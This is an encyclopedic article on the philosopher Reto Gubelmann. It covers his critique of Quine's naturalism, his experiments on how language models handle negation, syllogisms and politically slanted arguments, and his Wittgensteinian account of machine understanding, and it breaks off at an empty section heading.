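# Reto Gubelmann: philosopher of language and researcher on language models

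## Career: from Quine to language models

Reto Gubelmann is a Swiss philosopher of language and knowledge who also does experimental research in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and tests computer systems that handle human language. Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict words, which lets them analyse or generate language. Gubelmann is best known for arguing that LLMs do not perform speech acts such as asserting or promising, because they have no intentions.

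### Education and posts

The curriculum vitae on the University of Zurich's *Reto Gubelmann* page first lists a first pre-diploma in physics and mathematics at ETH Zurich (2005–06). Gubelmann then moved to the University of Zurich, where he took a BA in philosophy and linguistics (2006–09) and an MA in philosophy and multilingual text analysis (2009–12). His master's thesis, listed as *Proving God* in Philosophie.ch's *Reto Gubelmann* entry, dealt with the ontological arguments of Anselm of Canterbury and Alvin Plantinga, which try to establish God's existence by reasoning alone. He did his doctorate between 2013 and 2017, with P. Schulthess as first supervisor. He has taught at university level since 2013, mostly logic and theoretical philosophy.

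In 2018 he went to the University of St. Gallen, where he headed program development and finished as Director of Academic Affairs and Counselling. He also worked part-time as a postdoc at the chair of data science and NLP. Its holder, the computer scientist Siegfried Handschuh, was new too, and the University of St.Gallen (2018) introduced him to its staff that August. Gubelmann therefore ran his first experiments on language models while also working in university management.

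Since 2024 he has led a research group at the Digital Society Initiative, the University of Zurich's centre for research on digitalisation. He also teaches in the philosophy department as an external lecturer. He is working on a habilitation, the further qualification that Swiss and German universities traditionally expect of a professor. Its subject is reasoning in humans and in language AI, which he plans to study both philosophically and experimentally.

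### The critique of Quine

In his doctoral project, Gubelmann examined whether empirical science is "epistemically self-sufficient", that is, whether its own methods can justify everything it relies on, including its standards of evidence. The American philosopher W.V.O. Quine (1908–2000) thought that they could. Gubelmann argues against this view in *A Science-Based Critique of Epistemological Naturalism in Quine's Tradition* (2019), a book that draws on research from his doctoral years.

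Quine's naturalism rejects what he called "first philosophy", a standpoint outside science from which philosophers could certify or correct it. He held that science needs no support beyond observation and the testing of hypotheses by their predictions. This view rests on his picture of a web of belief, in which beliefs are tested against experience together and not one at a time. The UZH Digital Society Initiative's project page for *AI-R* gives an example. Someone believes that dogs and cats cannot get along, which implies that Carl the cat cannot get along with Rudy, the dog next door. The believer then sees the two sitting peacefully on a riverbank. Some belief has to change, but logic does not determine which. The believer can give up the general belief, or can decide that sitting side by side is not the same as getting along, in which case other beliefs about what peaceful sitting implies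 may have to change.

Gubelmann calls the core of Quine's position "justificatory monism", the view that there is only one basic way to justify any claim. In Quine's empiricist version, a statement that science needs is justified by helping to predict empirical data. The standards of evidence must be justified in the same way, so the monist has to use this rule to justify the rule itself. If there is no other kind of justification, epistemology (the theory of knowledge) has to become a branch of psychology that studies how people get from sensory contact with the world to scientific theories.

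Gubelmann uses science itself as the test case for naturalism and argues from experimental results wherever he can, because no naturalist can say that science does not exist. Critics of naturalism often point instead to something it supposedly leaves out, such as altruism. He thinks this strategy is weak, because a naturalist can always reply that altruism does not exist or that it comes down to the reproductive success of groups.

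The first half of the book examines three accounts of our most basic contact with the world. In Quine's, the most minimal, we receive only patterns of stimulation at our nerve endings, and a child learns to attach whole sentences to them as if each sentence were a single word. Tyler Burge, who is not a naturalist of Quine's kind, holds that perception already represents things in the world, though not yet in concepts. Gubelmann considers this an improvement but not enough, because a judgement applies a general property to a particular thing, and perception in Burge's sense does not do this. Penelope Maddy, a naturalist in Quine's tradition, goes furthest, crediting infants with concepts and a rudimentary logic before they have any language.

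Maddy relies on the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. In Spelke's experiments, an infant sees a display repeatedly until it loses interest. The experimenter then shows it new displays, some of them physically impossible, and measures how long it looks at each. Longer looking at the impossible event suggests surprise, and surprise suggests an expectation about how objects behave. Gubelmann replies that a claim about innate concepts needs very specific evidence, which looking times do not provide. An infant might tell two displays apart without having any concept of an object. He also published this criticism in a separate article on Maddy and Quine in the journal *Philosophia*. According to its abstract, on the University of St.Gallen's *Reto Gubelmann* page, this same line of research led Quine himself, in work published after his death, to give up the principle that humans have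 no innate concepts.

The dispute continues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* sets out an evolutionary case for innate concepts, referring to Spelke's later work. The case is that learning takes time and mistakes can kill, so one would expect evolution to build in knowledge of whatever is both vital and constant in the environment. This makes innate concepts plausible in general, but it doesn't show that any particular looking-time experiment has found one, which was Gubelmann's complaint.

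The second half of the book turns to the history of physics. Gubelmann argues that monists need scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least roughly true, even about things nobody can observe directly, and that they have no means of defending it. The philosopher Stathis Psillos defends realism by saying that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not near the truth. Gubelmann considers the defence of this argument viciously circular, and thinks that Psillos's way of handling past theories that were successful but false undermines it further. Maddy prefers to go case by case, and takes Jean Perrin's experiments of the early twentieth century to have established that atoms are real. Gubelmann argues that she needs a criterion with justifying force to get from Perrin's measurements to the reality of atoms, and that she does not have one. He concludes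 that the debate about realism belongs to philosophy, because it goes beyond anything scientists do to justify their claims.

The two halves prove different things. In his preface, Gubelmann calls it "an open question" whether science can explain how our contact with the world supports our theories. A naturalist can accept that and wait for better experiments, which might settle the question. The publisher's summary of Gubelmann's *A Science-Based Critique* makes the stronger claim that none of the psychological disciplines can provide this explanation. A naturalist can less easily wait for an answer to the argument about realism, but that argument works only against naturalists who accept that their position commits them to realism. Quine argued against scientific realism, and Maddy declines on principle to define scientific justification, so both have some room to resist.

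A companion article, *From shared stimuli to preestablished harmony* (Gubelmann 2019), is closer to Gubelmann's later subject because it concerns how two people can mean the same thing. It traces Quine's difficulties with this question over more than three decades. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine had explained the meaning of simple observation sentences through the stimulations that would lead a speaker to agree or disagree with them. But stimulations occur at a person's nerve endings, which no two people share, so this account makes meanings private and leaves communication unexplained. Quine eventually proposed a "preestablished harmony", in which natural selection has given human beings matching innate standards of similarity, so that scenes that look alike to one person also look alike to another.

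Gubelmann accepts that natural selection can make it plausible that scientific concepts have some objective validity, if the claim is read with care. Drawing on work by Robert C. Richardson, he doubts that it can also guarantee the harmony between speakers. In the book he even calls Quine's appeals to natural selection probably unscientific, which would be a problem for Quine because he recognised no standard but that of science.

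### From the web of belief to language models

Gubelmann's university profiles list these stages of his career but don't say why he turned to language models, so any explanation is an interpretation. The change was more gradual than the titles of his publications suggest. Both his Zurich degrees combined philosophy with the study of language, and the master's degree included computer analysis of texts. At St. Gallen he then had colleagues who trained and tested models.

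The philosophical link is the work of Robert Brandom, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh. Gubelmann names inferentialism and pragmatism as his influences on his profile at the UZH Digital Society Initiative. Pragmatism about meaning is the view that expressions get their meaning from norm-governed use in a community. People learn a word by learning how they ought to use it, and others correct them when they go wrong. Inferentialism, Brandom's form of pragmatism, puts inference at the centre of these norms, so that what follows from a claim, what supports it and what it rules out together fix its meaning. Someone who calls Rudy a dog, for example, is committed to Rudy being an animal and loses the right to call Rudy a cat. Brandom and others use the term "space of reasons" for the whole network of claims that people commit themselves to, justify and challenge in this way.

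Most of these inferences are not formal. A formal inference is valid because of its logical form, whatever its terms mean, as in "if all A are B and this is an A, then this is a B". A material inference is good because of what its non-logical words mean, as when someone concludes from "the flag is red all over" that it is not green. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) summarises Brandom's view that material inference comes first, reflecting what speakers do and the social norms that govern it, and that formal logic derives from this practice. Brandom's version, "strong" inferentialism, also leaves room for perception, so that seeing Rudy can play a part in inferences involving the claim that there is a dog on the riverbank. A more extreme version, "hyper-inferentialism", excludes perception.

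According to the AI-R page, inferentialists, especially Brandom, developed Quine's metaphor of the web. In an earlier profile, the UZH Digital Society Initiative's *Reto Gubelmann*, Gubelmann describes his thesis as a study of Quine's "empiricist inferentialism". That may be partly hindsight, since in the introduction to the 2019 book he calls Quine's position "empiricist justificatory monism". Yet the book's first footnote already contains the phrase "the game of giving and asking for reasons", which also opens the AI-R page, this time with a reference to Brandom. One can read the change as Gubelmann keeping the web but dropping Quine's account of what constrains it. Quine held that the web is ultimately constrained by stimulations at the nerve endings, which are private, whereas for Brandom the constraints are norms that speakers hold one another to. Those norms are public from the start,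 so the problem of the companion article does not arise in the same form.

The technical counterpart is natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one statement entails another, contradicts it or is neutral to it. "A woman is playing the cello" entails "someone is making music", contradicts "nobody is playing an instrument", and is neutral to "the concert has sold out". Inferentialists also explain meaning in terms of entailment and contradiction, and Gubelmann describes his research as connecting the two disciplines. He suspects that LLMs are better at association than at logical reasoning and wants to combine them with rule-based methods. Whether his hypothesis holds depends on how well current models reason.

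Gubelmann calls his method "impure conceptual analysis". Gubelmann (2024), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, a talk given in Göttingen, places it between two extremes. Apriorists, among whom he counts Maxwell Bennett and Peter Hacker, hold that empirical science has nothing to contribute to conceptual questions. Adherents of scientism, among whom he counts Quine, hold that analysing concepts is not a distinctive source of insight. Gubelmann thinks that scientific results can show that a conceptual analysis misses the point, and that conceptual analysis can help scientists by clarifying their terms and suggesting others. He cites Burge and the Zurich philosopher Hans-Johann Glock as models. The 2019 book already takes much the same approach in its discussions of infants and atoms.

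Following Rudolf Carnap, Gubelmann holds that experiments cannot decide between whole conceptual frameworks, because a framework helps to determine what counts as an empirical decision. This limit on his method matters for everything he later wrote on LLMs. He judges a framework by whether it inspires good research and whether its picture fits the data. In Göttingen he conceded that Brandom's framework had yet to be shown to inspire good research. Experimental results can therefore count against a theory of meaning without refuting it, and he gives no rule for how much contrary evidence is too much.

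### Collaborators

Gubelmann did much of this work with others. Handschuh, whose chair was Gubelmann's base in computer science, took his doctorate at Karlsruhe and led a research unit in Galway before becoming a professor in Passau and then St. Gallen. Christina Niklaus, an assistant professor at St. Gallen, specialises in computational argumentation, the analysis of arguments by machine. She wrote with Gubelmann and Handschuh about software that comments on students' arguments. She is also a partner in M-Rational, a project on argumentative AI and differing points of view, for which Gubelmann won funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation. Another partner is André Freitas of the Idiap research institute and the University of Manchester, who brings expertise in controlled natural language inference, according to the UZH Digital Society Initiative's *DSI postdoc Reto Gubelmann receives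 SNSF project funding*.

Marco Toscano, at Zurich, works on the conceptual side of M-Rational. Gubelmann had already thanked him in the 2019 book, along with Burge and Maddy, two of the book's main subjects. Ghassen Karray is a doctoral student in computational linguistics who trained in computer and data science at EPFL in Lausanne and worked for Intel on brain-inspired computing. According to the UZH Digital Society Initiative's *Ghassen Karray* page, his project is a method that combines neural networks with symbolic rules to identify the logical relations between claims and use them to map real people's webs of belief.

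Gubelmann also pursues these interests in law, working with Peter Hongler, a legal scholar at St. Gallen. *Natural Language Processing*, their 2021 working paper, discusses whether NLP would change normative reasoning in law. An article on the quality of legal arguments followed a year later. The two have also taught legal methodology together. In January 2026 Gubelmann circulated a call for a conference that he, Hongler and Désirée Klingler were organising at St. Gallen that August. Its questions included whether legal reasoning has always had a statistical element.

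## Experiments on how language models handle negation, inference and argument

Most of Gubelmann's experiments address the worry that a language model can give the right answer by relying on some regularity in its training data that has nothing to do with the task. NLP researchers call such a shortcut a shallow heuristic, and to detect one they need test sentences on which it gives a wrong answer. Gubelmann draws on logic and the philosophy of language to write these sentences. The models he tested in 2022 and 2023 are very small by today's standards, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the test designs have lasted better.

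### Negation

BERT and RoBERTa, two families of language models from the late 2010s, learned by filling in words that their developers had hidden in ordinary text, so researchers can test them with fill-in-the-blank sentences. In 2020 Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze gave such models pairs like "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". The models filled both blanks with much the same words, and Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models ignore negation.

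In *Context Matters*, Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) objected that such pairs also test whether a model can work out the setting in which a sentence is used. The pairs belong to the semantic tradition, which tends to treat a sentence as true or false whatever the setting. Pragmatics, the rival tradition, studies how the setting affects what a sentence conveys and whether it is appropriate. Someone who reads "birds cannot fly" on its own supplies a default setting, perhaps a biology lesson in primary school, and finds the sentence false. But a visitor looking at ostriches might sensibly say it. On this view, the models failed to work out the setting, which is different from failing to understand "not".

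Gubelmann and Handschuh included context in their test items. They first had RoBERTa-large complete "Jessica is a printer and she likes to ___". The model gave "draw" the highest probability, 21%, ahead of "write" and "travel". The test item then states that Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw, and continues "However, she does like to ___". Almost any activity except "draw" fits here, and a model's choice of "draw" can't be attributed to missing context. In the positive counterpart, Jessica tries to draw as often as possible, and the text continues "So, she really does like to ___", which makes "draw" a natural answer. The difference between how often the model repeats the earlier word in the negated and positive items measures its sensitivity to negation.

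The item is harder than it looks because the model already associates Jessica with drawing. The negated version also has "like to" both before "draw" and before the gap, so a model that simply copies from similar phrases would get it wrong. The experimenters generated some 12 million sentences from 43 templates, lists of names and professions, and words picked separately for each model.

All but two of the models were clearly sensitive to negation. The best was a RoBERTa-large that Gubelmann and Handschuh had trained further on more than 300,000 Wikipedia sentences containing negations. It repeated the word in about 8% of negated items and 52% of positive ones. Its error rate on negated items varied with their difficulty. The rate was almost 14% when the forbidden word was the model's top prediction and below 3% when it was the fiftieth. For BERT-large with the same extra training, the two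 rates were almost 40% and about 2%.

Gubelmann and Handschuh also inserted distracting sentences before the gap. The best model was hardly affected by a sentence saying that many people, but not Jessica, like to draw, but "Today is Tuesday and the Sun is shining" raised its error rate to 30%. They nevertheless concluded that this model understands negation, by which they meant that it responds competently to negated sentences in varied circumstances and about as well as people do. The 30% error rate is hard to reconcile with that standard. They called the weather sentence a questionable insertion, but granted that it would not make a human reader forget what Jessica dislikes.

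In a replication, Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024, *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*) identified a more serious problem, which was that the positive and negated sentences differed in more than negation. For example, every positive template contained "really", and no negated one did. Adding "really" to the positive sentences raised RoBERTa-large's repetition rate from 44% to 94%. Without "really" or "does" in either version, the gap between positive and negated items was only 17 points. A second flaw was that a model might not repeat the word even in the positive sentence, in which case its failure to repeat it in the negated one is no sign that it has processed the negation.

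Kletz and colleagues kept the built-in setting but corrected the rest of the test. They used a single pattern, "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___", and kept only the examples in which the model repeated the verb. Then they added one word at a time and recorded how far the repetition rate fell from 100%.

| Word added | Should repetition fall? | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
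| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "not" in the first sentence | yes | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| "not" in the second sentence | yes | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| "not" in both | hardly | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| "very" in the second sentence | hardly | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

BERT-base reacted more strongly to "very" than to "not". BERT-large, which had looked fairly sensitive in 2022, reacted about equally to both. Only RoBERTa-large behaved roughly as it should, and even it chose the forbidden verb in 17% of cases when the negation was in the first sentence and 35% when it was in the second. Gubelmann and Handschuh were therefore right that a test with context can reveal an ability that bare sentence pairs miss, but they credited too many models with it. The improved test works only for models that fill in missing words, so it can't be used on today's chatbots without a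 complete redesign.

### Shortcuts in inference

The same year, Gubelmann looked for shortcuts that models use in natural language inference. Models of the time scored well on MNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs in which crowdworkers wrote the second sentence to be entailed by the first, contradict it or be neutral towards it. Their performance often dropped sharply on pairs from other sources. In *A Philosophically-Informed Contribution to the Generalization Problem of Neural Natural Language Inference*, Gubelmann, Niklaus and Handschuh (2022) tested seven such models on syllogisms, the patterns of argument that Aristotle catalogued. For example, if all Germans are childcare workers and all childcare workers are fingerprint collectors, then all Germans are fingerprint collectors. If the second "all" is changed to "some", the conclusion no longer follows, but nothing contradicts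 it either, so the correct label is "neutral".

The team combined 12 valid, 12 contradictory and 12 neutral patterns with lists of nationalities, jobs and hobbies to make 121,500 items. The models did well on entailment and contradiction, but none reached 10% accuracy on neutral items, where guessing would have given about 33%. They failed because they followed a crude rule of thumb. They tended to answer "entailment" when premise and conclusion matched in whether they contained "some" or a negation, and "contradiction" when they didn't. The nationalities made no difference, so Gubelmann and his co-authors distinguished a shallow heuristic from a bias, a term they reserve for potentially harmful preconceptions that belong to a wider worldview.

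Further training on syllogisms brought two of the models to 100% on one set of neutral items, but their accuracy on MNLI fell by 14 and 43 percentage points. The team also tested a symbolic system, which applies explicit logical rules. It scored 89% on that set and 23% on a larger one, where the retrained models scored just over 60%.

MNLI itself was part of the problem. In *When Truth Matters*, Gubelmann, Kalouli and colleagues (2023) argued that only a claim can entail or contradict anything, since only a claim can be true or false. Yet MNLI labels the question "Did Loral harm national security?" as contradicting the statement that national security was not in danger, even though asking the question does not assert that anyone harmed anything. In a random sample of 1,000 premises, the team found 153 that were questions, commands or incomprehensible fragments.

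They then gave three models trained on MNLI 1,218 pairs with premises of this kind, all of which should count as neutral. Without suitable further training, the models were right in about 32% of cases. Gubelmann and his co-authors call this random, but the models may have learned to reproduce MNLI's labels. The crowdworkers had meant a third of these pairs to be neutral, so a model that reproduced their labels perfectly would also score about a third. Training on corrected examples raised the best model's score to 89% but somewhat reduced its accuracy on MNLI. In a small trial in December 2022, ChatGPT found an entailment in 54% of 96 pairs where there was none.

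Gubelmann, Katis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing the Varieties of Natural Language Inference*, surveyed the existing natural language inference (NLI) datasets by the kinds of inference they contain and filled two gaps with new datasets, one drawn from research on argumentative writing and the other made up of syllogisms. ChatGPT had difficulty with both, and further training only partly helped other models. Researchers still debate what the labels in these datasets mean. Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Reverse-engineering NLI*, consider the logical properties of the task poorly understood and often mischaracterised. A low NLI score can therefore reflect a disagreement over what counts as inference as well as a failure to reason.

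### Arguments for the left and the right

In *Assessing Reliability and Political Bias In LLMs’ Judgements*, Gubelmann and Karray (2025) tested chatbots for political bias by asking them to judge whether arguments were valid and looking for a political pattern in their mistakes. Researchers usually look for such bias with a questionnaire, but developers often tune chatbots to avoid taking sides on controversial topics.

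One argument used in the experiments concludes that Nikki Haley is a superior politician to Kamala Harris. Its premises are that any Republican politician is superior to any Democratic one, that Haley is a Republican, and that Harris is a Democrat. The first premise is absurd, but the argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if all the premises were. Swapping the parties and the names gives an argument for Harris with the same form, so there is no logical reason to accept one and reject the other. The experimenters made both arguments invalid by replacing "superior" in the first premise with "taller", since height implies nothing about political merit.

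Gubelmann and Karray also built material inferences. In one, the speaker prefers Haley because the Republican party is more competent in the areas that matter most to the speaker, foreign policy and reducing undocumented immigration. In the left-leaning version, those areas are access to abortion and healthcare. They took these issues from a poll on which party Americans trust more on different issues. The two versions differ in subject matter as well as party, so the formal pairs better isolate the effect of party.

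The dataset has 3,216 items in English and as many in German. The German items are about Swiss politicians. The 16 configurations came from ten models, six of which ran at two levels of numerical precision. Each model saw 0, 8 or 32 worked examples.

Average accuracy in English was 68% without examples and 77% with 32, where guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4o was by far the most accurate. With 32 examples it was right on 97% of invalid and 99% of valid English inferences, but it accepted almost a third of the invalid German ones as valid. As in the negation study, adding an irrelevant sentence greatly reduced accuracy. When the experimenters added "the sun rises every day" to a valid argument, the models without worked examples recognised it as valid only about 20% of the time. An extra premise can never make a formally valid argument invalid, so this is good evidence that the models were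 relying on something other than validity.

To measure bias, Gubelmann and Karray counted only errors. If FP is the number of invalid arguments a model accepts, FN the number of valid ones it rejects, and N the number of arguments on each side, then

bias = [(FP_right − FN_right) − (FP_left − FN_left)] / N

Suppose a model wrongly accepts 100 right-leaning arguments and wrongly rejects 30, and wrongly accepts 150 left-leaning arguments and wrongly rejects 45. With 1,000 arguments on each side, the score is ((100 − 30) − (150 − 45)) / 1,000, or −3.5%, where a negative score means a lean to the left. The average score in English was −6% without examples, −3% with 8 examples and −4% with 32. Eleven of the 16 configurations leaned left to a statistically significant degree, though GPT-4o showed almost no lean. The significance test treats repeated runs over the same items as independent, which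 makes borderline results seem more certain than they are. Gubelmann and Karray had expected more bias in material inferences, which leave more room for perspective, but found more in formal ones.

In German they found no clear lean either way, with averages between −3% and +1%. A labelling error may explain part of the difference from the English results. Their published list of German arguments labels as right-leaning the conclusion that Esther Friedli, of the right-wing SVP, is a worse politician than Eva Herzog, of the left-wing SP. The English list labels the corresponding conclusion about Haley and Harris as left-leaning, which is surely correct. If the German scores use the published labels, these items count in the wrong direction and could hide some of the bias.

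As a check, Gubelmann and Karray replaced the politicians with chess and poker players. The models favoured chess by 7% at first, but by only 1% on average with 32 examples. Gubelmann and Karray take this as a sign that the political bias is more firmly rooted. But individual models kept strong preferences unrelated to politics, which cancelled out in the average. With 32 examples, the larger Llama model favoured poker by 9 or 10%, while one version of Gemma favoured chess by 8%. The finding that the models are unreliable is therefore better supported than the finding that politics is a special case.

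According to UZH News, Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale found in another Zurich study that LLMs judge texts with a bias only when given information about the author or source. This is compatible with Gubelmann and Karray's result, because every argument in their dataset names a party, and a party label may work much like a source.

### Do language models only associate?

Gubelmann's hypothesis that LLMs associate better than they reason would explain results like these. In his profile at the UZH Digital Society Initiative, he calls LLMs "world-class associators". Using a distinction from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, he thinks they are very good at system 1 thinking, which is fast and intuitive, and poor at system 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. He favours neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a neural network with rules. The network handles the variety of ordinary language.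 The rules treat "all A are B" the same way whether it concerns Germans or Republicans, and an irrelevant remark about the sun cannot change how they apply.

A hybrid of this kind already works for a narrower task. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025), which Gubelmann co-wrote, presents a method that turns a sentence into a graph of its meaning, changes the graph using hand-written rules and generates a new sentence from the result. A final check tests whether the change had the intended logical effect. Human reviewers judged the sentences to be of good quality, and the method needs only small neural networks.

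The claim that LLMs reason poorly has held up less well. In 2022 Gubelmann and his co-authors thought larger models might master both syllogisms and everyday inference. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh tested 14 LLMs on syllogisms in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), and some were perfect at the symbolic part of the task. The ability varied across models, but Poddar and colleagues wondered whether LLMs were becoming formal reasoners.

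By late 2026 there was much stronger evidence. AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and proof assistants such as Lean can check many of the proofs. These programs accept a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so they reject text that merely resembles a proof, and even a long proof with a single bad step.

Such proofs refute Gubelmann's hypothesis if it means that systems built on LLMs are bad at deliberate logical reasoning. They are easier to reconcile with the neuro-symbolic design he favours, because a language model paired with a proof assistant is such a system. However, his hypothesis would suggest a different division of work between the two parts. The proof assistant can reject bad steps, but the neural network does much of the work of finding good ones. If a model writes a whole proof in ordinary mathematical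 prose and the formal check comes afterwards, the symbolic part contributes only certainty that the proof is correct.

A proof assistant can confirm a material inference, such as that a red flag is not green, only after someone has written down that nothing is red and green all over. Many everyday arguments cannot be checked even this way, because further information can undo them. The argument for preferring Haley weakens if her views on immigration are unusual for a Republican, whereas no new premise can undo a mathematical proof. Success in mathematics therefore does not show how well LLMs judge political or legal arguments. Gubelmann and Karray's study is directly relevant, but it would have to be repeated with current systems, because its models date from 2024 or earlier and none belonged to the later generation trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

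### AI-R and M-Rational

Gubelmann is pursuing the hybrid approach in AI-R, a four-year project that began in June 2024. He leads it with Martin Schüle of the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) and Gunter Lösel of the Zurich University of the Arts. According to the UZH Digital Society Initiative, they first aim to develop a better method for identifying both the logical relations that people claim hold between statements and those that really do. For example, someone who writes "therefore" claims that a conclusion follows, but it may not. The team then wants to map the beliefs of real people, political parties and companies. Finally, it wants to draw on creativity research to point users to places in their own map that deserve more thought, such as contradictions or unsupported beliefs.

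The central method was still at an early stage in the summer of 2025. The UZH Digital Society Initiative's *New PhD Position* invited applications until that August from doctoral students who would help develop it. Gubelmann also belongs to the team of a smaller ZHAW project, *reasonAI*, which started in November 2025 with a budget of CHF 43,000. Its researchers take the opposite approach and examine the inside of the neural network. They intervene in open reasoning models with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity down into parts that people can interpret more easily.

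M-Rational, the project with Niklaus and Freitas on differing points of view, is much larger, with a budget of CHF 886,000. The UZH Digital Society Initiative announced that the project would run for three years from September 2025, while Idiap's *M-RATIONAL* lists four years, from October 2025 to September 2029.

In a study of tax law, *On What it Means to Pay Your Fair Share* (2022), Gubelmann, Hongler and colleagues took first steps towards software that finds normative statements in tax research and suggests which conception of justice underlies each. They wanted to make unstated assumptions explicit and encourage debate across ideological divides. They found the results encouraging but saw room for improvement.

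M-Rational starts from the fact that NLP researchers usually treat the majority's answer as the truth when the people who label a dataset disagree. Idiap describes the project's aim as a middle way between forcing every view into one answer and accepting any view. The philosophers are to use inferentialism and the philosophy of science to work out what a perspective is and what makes one rational. The computer scientists are to develop ways to make LLMs identify the different positions in a debate and bring out the assumptions behind them, as well as new methods for evaluating the results.

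In *The Shift from Logic to Dialectic in Argumentation Theory*, Ivanova and Gubelmann (2025) show why evaluation will be difficult. They trace how research on argument quality has come to focus on dialectic (how an argument fares in an exchange with other people) at the expense of logic (whether its premises support its conclusion), and they want researchers to define and assess the two more separately. M-Rational will need that separation, because a conclusion can follow from one side's assumptions and still fail to persuade anyone who rejects them. In the study with Karray, the phrase "the areas that matter most to me" put the speaker's perspective into the premises, which gave each item a single right answer, but real political arguments seldom include such a phrase.

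## Can a language model understand language?

The experiments measured how models handle negations and arguments. Whether a model that handled them perfectly would understand language depends on what understanding is, and Gubelmann has given two answers that are hard to reconcile. *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks*, a preprint from December 2022, gives the earlier answer. It appeared in volume 99 of *Grazer Philosophische Studien* (cited as 2023) under a title that names BERT, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The paper argues that no existing model understands language, but that later models of much the same kind could. By May 2024, Gubelmann thought that LLMs might be able to perform any linguistic task and still not understand language.

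### Understanding as a skill

The 2022 account starts from Hans-Johann Glock's analysis of intelligence. For Glock, intelligence is a measure of how well someone grasps a situation or task, possibly a new one, in order to deal with it flexibly, and it shows in learning. Gubelmann treats understanding a language as a special case of intelligence. On this view, a being understands a language if it performs linguistic tasks about as well as people do and can adapt to new ones.

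Gubelmann draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor to say which tasks are linguistic. Suppose an ape has learned to press the button marked "banana", out of some 500 buttons, when it wants a banana. Its success can be defined without mentioning language, because it either gets the fruit or doesn't. Describing the banana correctly is different, because only a standard internal to language makes a description right. Taylor calls this "intrinsic rightness", and Gubelmann applies the idea to translating a sentence or judging whether one sentence entails another. A machine that could only produce the string that gets the ape its banana could not translate "banana" or identify what follows from something's being a banana, so Gubelmann denies that it would understand the word.

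Gubelmann takes from Wittgenstein the contrast between understanding something and having learned it by heart. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, a pupil can read if she produces the right words for a variety of texts that she could not have memorised, and we can judge this without looking inside her head. Gubelmann extends this test from new texts to new tasks. He imagines a program that translates Chinese into English as well as a person does, but produces gibberish when translating English into Chinese and cannot answer simple questions about a Chinese text. We would not say that it understands Chinese. A human translator might also need practice before she could answer such questions well, but if substantial training made no difference, we would suspect that she had been using a shortcut.

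BERT came surprisingly close to meeting this standard. Its general training took four days on 16 specialised chips, and it then needed only 30 minutes of further training on one chip to set a record on a question-answering test. Models based on BERT had also overtaken the human score on GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes natural language inference. Gubelmann warned that such scores do not show superhuman ability outside the test, and his own syllogism experiments of the same year support this.

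Gubelmann did not credit BERT with understanding, partly because it made mistakes with negation that no competent speaker would make. Negation matters in a customer survey, for example, where people may be satisfied or not satisfied. His second reason, which he thought stronger, was that BERT needed further training for each new task. In a Turing test, where a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation, the questioner can switch freely between debate, jokes and irony. GPT-3 already seemed to avoid both problems. Gubelmann also pointed out that understanding comes in degrees. We say that young children understand language, even though they often miss irony and cannot judge whether an argument is valid.

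Both obstacles were empirical, so progress could remove them. Chatbots now switch between tasks within a single conversation without retraining. By the 2022 criteria, there is a strong case that current systems understand language. The logical errors that Gubelmann and Karray later found are not enough on their own to refute it, given what Gubelmann said about children.

### The Chinese Room

Gubelmann also had to answer philosophers who think that no performance, however good, is enough for understanding. In a 1980 thought experiment, John Searle imagines himself locked in a room, receiving questions in Chinese, a language he does not know. An English rulebook tells him which characters to send back, and to people outside he seems to understand Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer has syntax but no semantics, because it too manipulates symbols only by their shape.

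Gubelmann replies that the rulebook resembles the older kind of AI that ran on explicit rules. Searle would be helpless if he received a character that the book did not list, whereas a neural network can adapt to new input. This reply is weak because a network's operations are arithmetic. Given enough time, Searle could carry them out by hand, including those that adjust the network during training, and still know no Chinese. Searle himself later imagined a "Chinese gym", in which a crowd of English speakers carries out the operations of a neural network. Gubelmann objects that the gym again leaves out how flexible the models are, but the people in the gym would not understand Chinese even if it were just as flexible.

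Gubelmann's more interesting reply to Searle is about meaning. A language model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Subtracting the vector for "male" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "female" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". Wittgenstein held that in a large class of cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language. On that view, a systematic record of use already captures meaning, and the line between syntax and semantics is less firm than Searle supposed. But such a record isn't enough for understanding, since a good dictionary also records how people use words. Gubelmann's argument therefore has to rely on the model's flexible performance as well as its vectors.

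Searle also held that understanding requires a brain, or something with the same causal powers. Gubelmann thinks this confuses what causes understanding with how we tell that someone has it. For example, an examiner who awards a language certificate does not check the candidate's brain. He similarly says that someone who uses the word "pain" in the right situations knows what it means, so a machine that cannot feel pain might know this too.

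Donald Davidson's view is harder to answer. He held that a being cannot have one mental capacity without the others, which implies that nothing can understand without having beliefs and desires. Gubelmann gives the example of a dog that hears "go inside and get your favorite toy" and fetches its ball. We say that the dog understood, without crediting it with everything Davidson requires. But the dog presumably wants the ball, and Gubelmann agrees that computer programs want nothing, so the example does not show that a being without desires could understand.

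### The octopus test

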